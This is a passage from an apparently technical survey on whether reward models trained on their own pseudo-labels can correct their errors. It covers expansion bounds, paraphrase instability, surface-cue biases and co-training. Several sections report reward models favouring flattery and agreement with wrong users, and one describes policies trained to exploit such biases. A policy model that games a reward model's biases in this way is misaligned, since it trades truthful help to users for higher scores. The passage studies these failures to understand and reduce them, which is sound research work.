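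3. A consistent model gives neighbours the same label. It therefore gets those 200 pairs wrong as well, and contradicts their pseudo-labels.
4. It also contradicts the 120 wrong pseudo-labels that it corrected, which makes at least 320 disagreements.
5. The true rule contradicts only the 200 wrong pseudo-labels and is also fully consistent, so it scores better on the training objective.

In general, a consistent model that keeps v wrong labels has at least (200 − v) + (5v − 200) = 4v disagreements. This exceeds 200 when v is more than 50, so the minimiser keeps at most 50 wrong labels. It could also make new mistakes on pairs with correct pseudo-labels, but no more than the number of wrong labels it kept, or its disagreements would exceed 200. It therefore makes at most 100 errors in total, which is the 10% in the theorem.

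A model could avoid step 3 by giving neighbours different labels, but the penalty on inconsistency makes this costly. With the penalty included, Wei and colleagues prove a bound for every model, whether or not it minimises the objective. If e is the seed model's error,

error ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) × inconsistency − e.

The theorem follows because the minimiser can do no worse than the true rule, which has a disagreement of e and an inconsistency of at most μ. Substituting these two values gives the bound on the new error.

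Applying the same inequality to the seed model gives a way to test the expansion assumption. The seed model never disagrees with its own labels, so the inequality becomes

inconsistency of the seed model ≥ e(c − 1)/c.

For any c above 3, the share of pairs on which the seed model is inconsistent must therefore be more than two thirds of its error rate. If its error rate is 20% and c = 5, some alteration must change its answer on at least 16% of pairs. If a seed model is often wrong but rarely inconsistent, that is evidence against expansion. The evidence is not conclusive if the developer tries only a few alterations per pair, because a pair counts as inconsistent if any alteration changes the answer, including one the developer didn't try.

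In the earlier example, the seed model had learned to prefer longer responses. Suppose the permitted alterations only replace words with synonyms and never change which response is longer. The length rule is then perfectly consistent and fits every pseudo-label, so it minimises the objective and keeps all of its errors. Expansion fails because the wrongly labelled pairs have no correctly labelled neighbours. If the alterations also include padding, they can make the shorter, more accurate response the longer one. The seed model labels this new pair correctly, and the length rule becomes inconsistent. Consistency training can therefore remove an error only if some alteration changes the feature that caused it without changing which response people prefer.

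### How small the separation failure has to be

If the seed model has error e in both classes, the new error is guaranteed to be lower than e only when

μ < e(c − 3)/(2c).

The most favourable c the theorem allows is 1/e, which makes the limit e(1 − 3e)/2. The table applies this limit to several seed models.

| Seed model's error (e) | Largest c | Improvement guaranteed if μ is below | Bound on new error if μ = 0 | Bound on new error if μ = 1% |
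|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.5% | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The limit peaks at 1/24, about 4.2%, when the seed model's error is one sixth. It is lower for a weaker seed model, which leaves less room for expansion, and for a stronger one, which leaves less error to remove. A smaller c lowers the limit further. At c = 4 and an error of 20%, μ has to be below 2.5%.

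The bell curves show that this requirement is hard to meet. When the centres of two classes lie two standard deviations apart, as in Ben-David and colleagues' counterexample, about 24% of examples lie within half a standard deviation of the boundary, and this share is the separation failure μ at the smaller of the two radii. A seed model with an error of 10% would have c = 3.9 at this radius, so μ would have to be below 1.1%, which requires centres about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Tripling the radius raises c to 9.6 and the limit on μ to 3.4%, but the larger alterations cross the boundary so much more often that the centres would have to be 6.6 standard deviations apart.

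The theorem barely covers some seed models in published experiments and does not cover others, yet all three discussed here improved. Llama3-8B in the SSRM experiments got 31.2% of RewardBench pairs wrong after training on its seed labels. If the benchmark's labels are correct and the model's error on the unlabelled pool was similar, the theorem guaranteed improvement only for μ below 1.0%. Gemma-2B's error of 47.6% was far above one third. SER's Llama3-8B seed model disagreed with 43.1% of the labels on HH-RLHF. Even if a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong, independently of the model's errors, its true error would be about 36%, which is still above one third.

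### What falls outside the theorem

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for improvement but not necessary, and Wei and colleagues' experiments include gains that it does not cover. For each of six pairs of datasets, they trained an image classifier on one dataset, used it to pseudo-label the other, and trained a new classifier on those labels. Training on pseudo-labels alone raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.5 to 7.9 points. Adding a consistency penalty raised it by a further 0.3 to 19.1 points. In one case the first classifier was right only 35.8% of the time on the new dataset, and accuracy still rose to 41.7% with the penalty. These figures come from single runs and give the best accuracy reached during training, so the small differences mean little.

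The SSRM, SER and GRAM-R² loops have no consistency penalty, so the theorem does not cover them, even if preference pairs expand well. ConsistRM rewards consistency, but only between repeated judgements of the same pair. A model can judge a pair the same way every time and still judge a reworded copy differently, so the theorem does not cover ConsistRM either.

Lang and colleagues also show that the theorem can cover examples left unlabelled by a confidence filter only if it counts them as the seed model's errors. The pairs the filter drops and the wrong labels it keeps must then add up to less than one third of each class. GRAM-R² dropped a third of its new pairs in each round, so it would miss this limit even if every label it kept were correct. A developer could apply the theorem to the retained pairs alone, but the guarantee would then cover only pairs like those. In the earlier counterexample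 to SER's theorem, the errors were on the pairs the filter had dropped.

No one can compute the exact minimiser either, because training uses smooth losses instead of counts and no program can check every altered copy of every example. Wei and colleagues approximate the penalty with virtual adversarial training, which searches for the small change to an image that most alters the model's prediction, then trains the model to resist it. The inequality in the proof holds for every model, so an imperfect minimiser still has a guarantee, but only in terms of its disagreement and inconsistency over the whole population. Wei and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples of unlabelled data, which adds a term that grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For a reward model with billions of weights, this term would probably be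 too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

Finally, expansion has to hold for every set up to the size of the seed model's error. If 1% of a class consists of pairs on an unusual subject whose only neighbours are one another, that group has an expansion factor of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to the class as a whole. The seed model could be wrong on the entire group, and a consistent model could keep all those errors.

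Wei and colleagues looked for direct evidence of expansion in images from BigGAN, an image generator, so that they could search a whole population of images instead of a fixed sample. Their classifier mislabelled 6.26% of the images. Within the distance they used, 20% of images had a neighbour in the mislabelled set, so the neighbourhood was about 3.2 times the size of the set, just above the threshold of 3. However, this measures the expansion of only one set, and some of its subsets may expand less. Self-training with a consistency penalty reduced the error to 4.31%. It corrected mislabelled images more often when they were closer to the images where the search had started. The proof would predict this pattern, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the drop in error.

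### Later versions of the bound

In Wei and colleagues' bound, part of the seed model's error remains even when μ is zero. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) worked from an earlier version of Wei and colleagues' paper and removed this remainder in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*. They consider only models with inconsistency of at most μ and choose the one that agrees best with the seed model.

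Their result needs c to be only above 1, but for every set up to half of a group, where Wei and colleagues need expansion only for sets up to the size of the seed model's error. The groups can be parts of a class, such as individual dog breeds within "dog", so a class need not hang together as a whole. In each group, the seed model must choose the correct label more often than any other, by a margin γ. When the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population, the bound is

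new error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 4μ/γ.

The seed model's error affects the bound only through γ. With two classes and an error of 20% in every group, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the new error is at most 20μ for any c of at least 2. The table compares this bound with Wei and colleagues' bound at c = 5.

| Separation failure (μ) | Wei and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.3% | 2% |
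| 0.5% | 11.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 15.0% | 40% |

The newer bound is better only when μ is below about 0.6%, and at 1% it no longer guarantees any improvement. But it also covers weak seed models. If the seed model's error is 40%, which Wei and colleagues' theorem excludes, the newer bound guarantees improvement when μ is below 0.67%.

Wei and colleagues prove a result for learning without any labels that helps explain why the seed model's accuracy can matter so little. If every subset of up to half of each class expands, and μ is small, a consistent model that uses every class often enough must recover the true classes almost exactly, though it may give them the wrong names. For preference pairs, this leaves only the true rule and its reverse, so the seed model only has to be right often enough to select the true rule.

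Lang and colleagues instead relax the definition of consistency. In the original theorem, an example counts as inconsistent if even one of its altered copies receives a different label, a standard ordinary neural networks rarely meet. Lang and colleagues require only that most neighbours of most examples receive the same label, but the neighbourhoods must then stay large even without their weakest connections. They also derive a different bound, whose expansion condition depends on the mistakes the new model can make. On film reviews labelled by a crude keyword rule, they estimated that expansion was large enough to meet a condition like Wei and colleagues' in one class but too small in the other.

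Repeated self-training on a fixed pool can reduce the error further, but not to zero. If c stays the same, applying Wei and colleagues' bound repeatedly lowers the maximum error towards 2cμ/(c − 3). With c = 5 and μ = 1%, a seed error of 20% falls to at most 12.5% after one round and 8.75% after two, and the bound levels off at 5%.

*COSMOS* (2026) chains the bound in this way for federated learning, where many devices train their own models and share only pseudo-labels with a server. Each round passes labels to the server and back, so the error shrinks twice. At c = 5, with matching data on the devices and the server, it falls by a factor of four per round, apart from a sampling term. The bound still requires an error of at most one third and expansion above 3, but *COSMOS* now has to assume that the error condition holds in every round. It also assumes that further training on human labels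 never raises the error, and that part of the training objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is not generally true for deep networks. The bound has no term for separation failure, although one of its conditions allows for some, so the steady fall towards zero is probably realistic only when μ is negligible.

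## Whether preference comparisons have the neighbours the theorem needs

In Wei and colleagues' theorem, the developer chooses what counts as an altered copy, and the guarantee depends on that choice. For photographs the choice is fairly easy, since cropping rarely changes what a picture shows. Choosing is harder for preference pairs because the label depends on a comparison between two texts, and a change to either text could alter the result. The obvious candidates are paraphrases, changes of format and small edits.

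### Similar wording, opposite labels

One maths question in RewardBench concerns a triangle inside a circle, with the diameter AB as one side and an angle of 14° at A. The angle at B is 76°. Suppose two responses reach 76°, and people prefer the first because it explains the steps more clearly. If one digit changes so that the first response ends with 75°, it is wrong, and the second response is now better.

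A long rewrite, however, can leave the label unchanged. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An expanded solution should still be preferred to an incorrect one, yet it differs from its original by far more words than the 75° response, which is nearly identical to its own. Neighbours therefore have to be alterations that preserve meaning, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether they do.

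Automatic checks may not catch rewrites that change which response is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should leave the preference unchanged. For some rewrites, they required a minimum similarity between numerical summaries of the old and new texts, but a changed digit would probably pass that test. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and they note that nothing strictly guarantees the same meaning, although small manual checks looked reasonable. These checks are not enough for Wei and colleagues' theorem, which tolerates label changes in at most about 4% of pairs.

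Even a faithful paraphrase can reverse a label that depends on style. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, collected four responses to each prompt, varying in features such as formality and technicality, then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. A terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A paraphrase that made the formal response chattier could make it lose the comparison. Labels on close comparisons are the most vulnerable, since a slight change in quality can reverse them.

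Reformatting carries the same risk. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so turning that list into prose could change which response most annotators prefer. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by applying each change of style to both responses, which should reduce the appeal of both about equally.

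### A version with weaker conditions

Lang and colleagues require expansion only for sets that the new model (the *student*) could produce through its pattern of right and wrong answers, and they require the student's labels to be stable only under most alterations. If a student changes its label on a random neighbour 2% of the time on average, then at most 20% of examples can have more than a 10% chance of such a change, though every example may still have some neighbour on which the student's label changes.

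Their bound on corrected pseudo-labels applies to one class at a time. Let α be the share of that class with wrong pseudo-labels, which must be below one half. Let U be the set of correctly pseudo-labelled examples that the student also gets right, and around which it is stable. The class expands by c if, for every student that training could produce,

share of wrongly pseudo-labelled examples with a neighbour in U > c × share of correctly pseudo-labelled examples in U.

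Sets U below a minimum size are exempt. The bound is then

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × unstable share.

Disagreement is defined as before, and the unstable share is the share of examples around which the student changes its label too often. The student must also fit the pseudo-labels reasonably well, meaning that it disagrees or is unstable on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of examples.

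The student is right about the examples in U and stable around them, so it tends to give their neighbours the right label too, including neighbours with wrong pseudo-labels. Some of its disagreements with the pseudo-labels must then be corrections. If there are no such neighbours, c is zero and the bound is disagreement plus α. This is the worst case, in which the student keeps every wrong label and each disagreement adds a new error. If the student is stable everywhere, the bound guarantees an improvement when disagreement is below 3cα/2.

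This version suits real training better because it covers any student that meets the conditions, even one that does not minimise the training objective exactly. It also allows c below 1. However, its c measures how far correct labels reach into the wrongly labelled examples, so it is not comparable with the c in Wei and colleagues' theorem.

### The test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tried to measure c on IMDb film reviews. Their rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. It left all other reviews unlabelled, so only 6% received a label. The student was a linear classifier applied to the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers.

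Checking every possible set is computationally intractable, so they used an approximation:

1. Train a student on a random 80% of the pseudo-labelled reviews.
2. For each wrongly labelled review, write a neighbour that the rule labels correctly. For example, the rule calls a review positive if it describes watching the film as "an incredible burden". One paraphrase removes the word, and GPT-4 then rewrites a sentence to include "horrible". A classifier trained on true labels checks that the sentiment has not changed.
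3. Find the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose new neighbour the student gets right, and divide it by the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right.
4. Repeat with five students and keep the lowest ratio as the estimate of c.

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pseudo-labels (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
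| Student's disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's measured error | 4% | 35% |

The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula and leave out the unstable share. They correctly separated the class where the student removed most of the wrong labels from the class where it did not, which is encouraging but covers only two classes of one dataset. The measured errors are the worst of five runs. The student's average error on positive reviews was 31%, slightly lower than the rule's. Five students are unlikely to include the one with the lowest ratio, so the estimates of c are probably somewhat high.

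The results depend heavily on what the student can represent. Another student in the same experiments used only word counts, so it could represent the labelling rule exactly. It learned that rule, repeated its errors on the labelled reviews, and was right on 50.1% of all test reviews, compared with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student. In self-training, the new reward model is usually the same kind of model as the one that produced the labels, so it can presumably reproduce the old errors too, as in the bare loop.

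Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for examples that have no pseudo-label, such as the pairs that a confidence filter drops. The bound requires those examples to have enough neighbours among the labelled ones. SER's convergence theorem lacked this link between unlabelled and labelled examples. On the unlabelled film reviews, the student's worst errors were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, within the bounds of 37% and 33%.

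### Running the test on preference pairs

The same procedure would work for a reward model if the developer had a pool of pairs with hidden human labels, preferably several per pair. The developer would label the pool with the seed model and compare the results with the human labels to find the wrong pseudo-labels. For each wrong one, the developer would look for a rewording on which the seed model picks the right response, and have people confirm that their preference had not changed. The developer would then calculate the ratios from several students trained on random parts of the pool.

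The search for rewordings could use a method from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). The method finds the words that most influence each response's score, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar phrases, and repeats until the reward model's ranking reverses. The paper applies this to pairs that the model ranks correctly. Starting from wrongly ranked pairs instead would produce the neighbours that the expansion test needs.

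A single estimate of c for the whole pool would not be enough, because an average hides errors confined to one kind of pair. Lang and colleagues' bounds hold for any division of the examples into groups that each share a label, so a developer could estimate c separately for, say, pairs in which the shorter response is better. A low value there would be a sign of such errors. The statistical guarantee on the estimate also weakens as the student becomes more complex, so it may be useful for a linear classifier but probably not for a reward model with billions of weights.

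No published study appears to have run this test on preference pairs. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, in which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained larger reward models on the labels of smaller ones. In one case the larger model beat the smaller by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset that supplied the labels and by 0.52 points on another dataset about harmlessness. So some correction seems possible, but they did not measure neighbourhoods, and the gain may come more from the larger model's pretraining than from expansion.

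### How often rewording changes the verdict

Without a direct test, the best available measurements are of how often a reward model reverses its ranking of two responses when the wording changes. Frequent reversals make the model less reliable, but some can help self-training, because a pair that the model ranks wrongly in one wording and correctly in another has the kind of neighbour the theorems require.

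Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on rewritten pairs and found substantial drops in accuracy across model types and sizes. The conventional scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct response always puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

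They also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations. Its results allow a rough version of the check described earlier. If Wei and colleagues' expansion condition holds, the number of pairs on which alterations change a model's verdict must be more than two thirds of the number it gets wrong. The share of verdicts that change is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because changes from wrong to right offset some of those from right to wrong.

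| RewardBench category | Error on original pairs | Drop in accuracy after one paraphrase | Two thirds of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.4% | 5.0 points | 4.3% |
| Chat Hard | 29.4% | 6.6 points | 19.6% |
| Safety | 15.4% | 11.8 points | 10.3% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 4.9 points | 8.9% |

Chat and Safety pass, and the other two categories fall short. Chat Hard, where one model scored below chance after SSRM, falls furthest short. The shortfall is weak evidence against expansion there, because each pair has only one paraphrase. Passing is also weak evidence for expansion, partly because some paraphrases may have changed which response was better.

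Different ways of counting changed verdicts suit different theorems. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the goal description given to models that score recorded attempts at a task from images. One of its measures is the share of attempts that get a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another, which resembles the strict inconsistency in Wei and colleagues' theorem. Another is how often a rewording reverses the original judgement, which is closer to Lang and colleagues' average.

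Zhou and Li reworded only the prompts and tested whether a model ranked the same four responses identically under three equivalent phrasings. Models that output a numerical score tended to combine accuracy with consistency better than models that write out a judgement, in which more of one seemed to mean less of the other. Consistency alone is therefore a doubtful sign of quality. The most accurate of the 24 models chose the intended response in only 70% of pairs.

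Training can reduce the instability. Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores, which is a form of consistency regularisation. In Chat Hard, the accuracy drop across all rewrites shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the rewritten pairs but fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the originals. The penalty also helped with kinds of rewrite not used in training. However, the experiment used ordinary training labels, so it does not show whether consistency corrects wrong pseudo-labels.

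### Why errors from surface cues resist correction

A surface cue is a feature, such as length, list formatting or flattery, that a model uses as a substitute for quality. As in the earlier example of the length rule, changing a response without removing the cue leaves the model's error in place. Ordinary paraphrases usually keep the cue. For example, a flattering response is still flattering after it is paraphrased.

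Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs in a class have wrong pseudo-labels because the worse response is longer, and that rewording changes which response is longer in only four of them. Only those four would have a correctly labelled neighbour, so c would be at most 4/200, or 0.02. A perfectly accurate and stable student would disagree with 20% of the pseudo-labels. With c = 0.02, the bound on its error would be 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.03), or 39%, compared with 10% if c were 1. The theorem therefore could not rule out that this student makes nearly twice as many errors as the seed model.

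*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers some evidence that such errors persist across many wordings. For each prompt containing a misconception, the experiment sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. For a significant share of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Because each average covers 64 responses, these errors do not depend on an unlucky choice of words.

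Fein and colleagues measured several such biases in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the leaderboards. The table's first two columns of results show how often each model preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one, before and after the correct solution was made more verbose. The next column shows how often the model preferred a wrong answer suggested by a user, on questions it answers correctly on its own. The last shows how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with an admission of doubt.

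| Reward model | Correct solution, concise | Correct solution, verbose | Sides with a wrong user | Penalty for expressing doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27.1 points |

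The older model strongly favours long solutions, but the four recent ones favour short ones. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. A developer who assumes that the seed model prefers longer responses could therefore be guarding against the wrong error. These tests use questions with definite answers, and the biases may be larger or smaller on open-ended requests.

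Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on open-ended requests. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one cue at a time and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per cue. On average, four reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and for vague claims, but only about 15% for list formatting, where the models' preferences were close to people's. On average, the cues correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

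The average probably overstates the models' errors. The two responses in each pair differ mainly in the cue, so many comparisons may have been close, and a majority vote of three people is unreliable when the comparison is close. For flattery, people chose each version about half the time, so even an unbiased model would often have disagreed with the recorded majority.

Surface errors can still have correctly labelled neighbours if the alterations change the cue. For example, Fein and colleagues' test of agreement includes only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. Whenever the model sides with a wrong user, the same question without the user's suggestion is therefore a neighbour that it judges correctly. On factual questions the better answer is the same in both versions, so a penalty for inconsistent judgements across such pairs could counteract this bias.

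The developer has to know about a cue to target it, and has to be right that people are indifferent to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which a response with an exaggerated cue always lost. Conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured those cues more than people did before retraining. Length poses a similar problem because part of its link to reward reflects real information, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out.

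Cues can also be hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Beigi and colleagues in which responses that exploited a reward model through length and through flattery occupied nearly the same region of its internal representations. Training a policy to exploit one bias also increased the other. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation, but doing the same for agreement with users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

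Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on Lang and colleagues' theorem to describe another way a student model can correct its labeller's errors. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which a weak labelling model can use, and a hard pattern, which only a stronger student can learn. For reward models, this might be a pair in which the better response is both longer and more accurate. A student could learn about accuracy from such pairs and then correct the labels of pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate. This assumes that the student can use a pattern the labelling model cannot, and a reward model that trains on its own labels usually has no such advantage over its previous version.

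## Two views: when one model's labels can correct another's errors

A reward model has trouble correcting its own errors because it uses the same information to label a pair and to train on it. A second model with different information might make different mistakes, so the two could learn from each other's labels, a procedure called *co-training*.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced it for finding the home pages of university courses. They described each web page in two ways, by the words on the page and by the words in links pointing to it. Each description is a *view*, and their theory makes two assumptions about the views:

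- Each view is *sufficient*, meaning that some rule which reads only that view gives every example its true label.
- The views are *independent given the label*. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page say nothing about the words in its links.

Blum and Mitchell started with 12 labelled pages and trained one classifier on each view. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about in a small random pool, then both trained on the enlarged set. Over five random splits of the data, the page classifier's average error fell from 12.9% to 6.2% and the link classifier's from 12.4% to 11.6%. The average error of the two combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. They did not compare these results with a classifier trained on its own labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having two views.

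### Why a student can learn from wrong labels

Suppose one model, the labeller, reads the first view and writes pseudo-labels, and a student that reads only the second view trains on them. Let a be the labeller's error rate and e the student's true error rate. With two possible labels, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their errors are independent,

disagreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a + (1 − 2a)e.

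This is the earlier formula for noisy test labels, with the labeller in place of the annotator. Independence given the label guarantees the formula only within each class. For preference pairs, the formula also holds across both classes combined, because a model that satisfies the swap rule has the same error rate in each.

As long as the labeller's error rate a is below 50%, a student's disagreement with the pseudo-labels rises with its true error, so the student that disagrees least is also the most accurate. If the labeller is wrong on 30% of pairs, a student that is also wrong on 30% disagrees with it on 42% of pairs, and a student that is wrong on 10% disagrees on 34%. A perfect student disagrees only on the 30% that the labeller got wrong.

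Blum and Mitchell's theorem generalises this. If the views are independent given the label, and the student's learning method can cope with random label noise, then a labeller only slightly better than chance can train a student to any desired accuracy. A weaker labeller requires more unlabelled data, because the student's errors have less effect on how often it disagrees with the labeller. With a labeller that errs on 45% of pairs, a ten-point difference in the student's error changes disagreement by only one point.

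The student must not be able to reconstruct the labeller's view, because it could then copy every pseudo-label, which would bring disagreement to zero and leave it with the labeller's 30% error rate. If the two models' errors are independent, disagreement cannot fall below the labeller's error rate, so lower disagreement on new pairs is a sign that the models share mistakes.

The argument depends less on sufficiency. If the student's view lacks some of the information the student needs but the errors remain independent, minimising disagreement still selects the best rule that view allows, though that rule will make some mistakes.

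### Disagreement as a bound on error

The same formula gives an upper limit on error that we can calculate with almost no human labels. Subtracting e from both sides gives disagreement − e = a(1 − 2e), which is never negative if the student is better than chance. The student's error, and by symmetry the labeller's, is therefore at most the disagreement between them.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves a version of this that allows for sampling error, more than two labels, and models that abstain on some examples, as a reward model with a confidence filter does. Without human labels, the result holds only up to a renaming of the classes, so a small labelled sample is still needed to tell the true rule from its reverse.

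Blum and Mitchell point out that independence is a very strong assumption. It means that any page text found among course pages can occur with any link text found there. Two examples that share either view must have the same label, and chains of shared views connect the whole class, so every example in it must have the same label. The only rules under which the two views never conflict are therefore the true rule, its reverse, and the two rules that give every example the same label. Blum and Mitchell take this as a reason to doubt that real views are independent, because if they were, unlabelled data alone would almost determine the classes.

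### Weaker assumptions

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced independence with *weak dependence*. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state it as follows. Take any set S₁ of examples in a class, chosen by the first view, and any set S₂ chosen by the second. For some fixed α above zero,

share of S₁ that is also in S₂ ≥ α × share of the class in S₂.

Independence is the case where the two shares are always equal. Let S₁ be the examples that the labeller labels. Suppose all of those labels are correct and the student gets a share ε of the examples wrong. Applying the condition to the student's mistakes shows that the student's error on the whole class is at most ε/α. If α = 0.5 and the student gets 2% of the labelled examples wrong, it gets at most 4% of the whole class wrong.

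SER's convergence theorem lacked this link between the confident pairs and the rest. If a student with its own view makes no mistakes on the confident pairs (ε = 0), it also makes none on the rest of the class.

Balcan and colleagues weaken the assumption further, to a form of expansion across two views instead of among neighbours within one. Each model is confident about some members of a class, and the condition is

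share where exactly one is confident ≥ ε × the smaller of (share where both are, share where neither is).

If ε = 0.5 and both models are confident about 10% of the class, only one model must be confident about at least another 5%, and on those examples its labels can train the other. Labelling can reach nearly the whole class in a single round under weak dependence, but may need many rounds under this condition. For instance, the examples might form clusters in each view, with each cluster in one view linked to only three in the other, so that labels spread a few clusters at a time.

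In exchange, the theorem requires models that are never confident and wrong, a condition no reward model meets. Balcan and colleagues also give a rough analysis of what happens when a small share of the links join examples with different labels. Correct "positive" labels spread through the positive class and, after a delay, wrong ones spread through the negative class. Each spreads at a rate roughly proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the share of the class it has reached. With classes of equal size, accuracy peaks when the two shares add to 100%, for instance when the labels have reached 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. After that, the wrong labels spread faster than the correct ones. If the process continues until everything is labelled positive, accuracy in this example falls from 90% to 50%.

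Their simulations, with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of links joining opposite labels, followed this pattern. Swapping the responses in a preference pair reverses its label, so the pairs could not all end up labeled "first is better", but wrong labels could still spread through misleading links. The models' confidence would keep growing after their accuracy had peaked, so a developer would need human labels to know when to stop.

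More recent theory still needs strong assumptions. In *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training Under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, Pan and Woodard (2025) again assume that each view, such as a text or its accompanying image, is sufficient to predict the label, and that the views are independent given the label. They bound each classifier's new error by a weighted average of the two old errors plus a constant, and conclude that the larger error shrinks by a fixed factor every round, down to a floor. This conclusion does not appear to follow from the bound, since a weighted average of two 20% errors is still 20%.

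### Two judges that share their errors

Suppose two judges each pick the wrong response in 30% of pairs. Adding their error rates counts every disagreement once and every shared error twice, so

share where both are wrong = (a + b − disagreement)/2,

where a and b are the two error rates. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, use this relation to show that fixed error rates are compatible with anything from |a − b| to a + b disagreement. The table compares independent judges, who disagree on 42% of pairs, with judges who disagree on only 20%.

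| Out of 1,000 pairs | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 300 | 300 |
| The judges disagree | 420 | 200 |
| Both are right | 490 | 600 |
| Both are wrong | 90 | 200 |
| Wrong labels among those they agree on | 90 of 580 (16%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| First judge's errors that the second gets right | 210 of 300 | 100 of 300 |

The overlapping judges look better to a developer without human labels because they agree more often. A filter that keeps only the labels they agree on keeps more pairs, but a larger share of those labels is wrong. A developer who assumed that the judges were independent and equally accurate would infer from their 20% disagreement that each had an error rate of about 11%, when the true rate is 30%.

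Errors can overlap even if neither judge influences the other, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose both judges err on 10% of the easy half of the pairs and 50% of the hard half, independently within each half. Each judge's overall error rate is still 30%, but they disagree on 34% of pairs and are both wrong on 13%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent across all pairs.

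A few hundred pairs with reliable human labels are enough to detect a large overlap in the judges' errors. With 500 pairs, the estimated share on which both judges are wrong has a standard error of one to two percentage points, which is small enough to easily distinguish 9% from 20%. The labels must be reliable because two perfect judges tested against labels with a 25% error rate would appear to share every mistake.

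### Why the gains stop

Wang and Zhou study a version of co-training in which each model trains on the seed labels and the other model's pseudo-labels, but never on its own. They find that it doesn't matter whether the models differ because they use two views or because they apply two learning methods to the same data. Their guarantee requires the models to disagree enough at the start. If both have the same error rate, the share of examples they disagree on must be more than 1.5 times that rate.

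The two independent judges above don't meet the condition for improvement, because they disagree on 42% of pairs and would need to disagree on more than 45%. Wang and Zhou show that when two views are independent and have error rates of at most one in six, the condition can hold until those rates have fallen to three quarters of their starting values, or further if the models started out more accurate. The condition is sufficient, so models that don't meet it may still improve.

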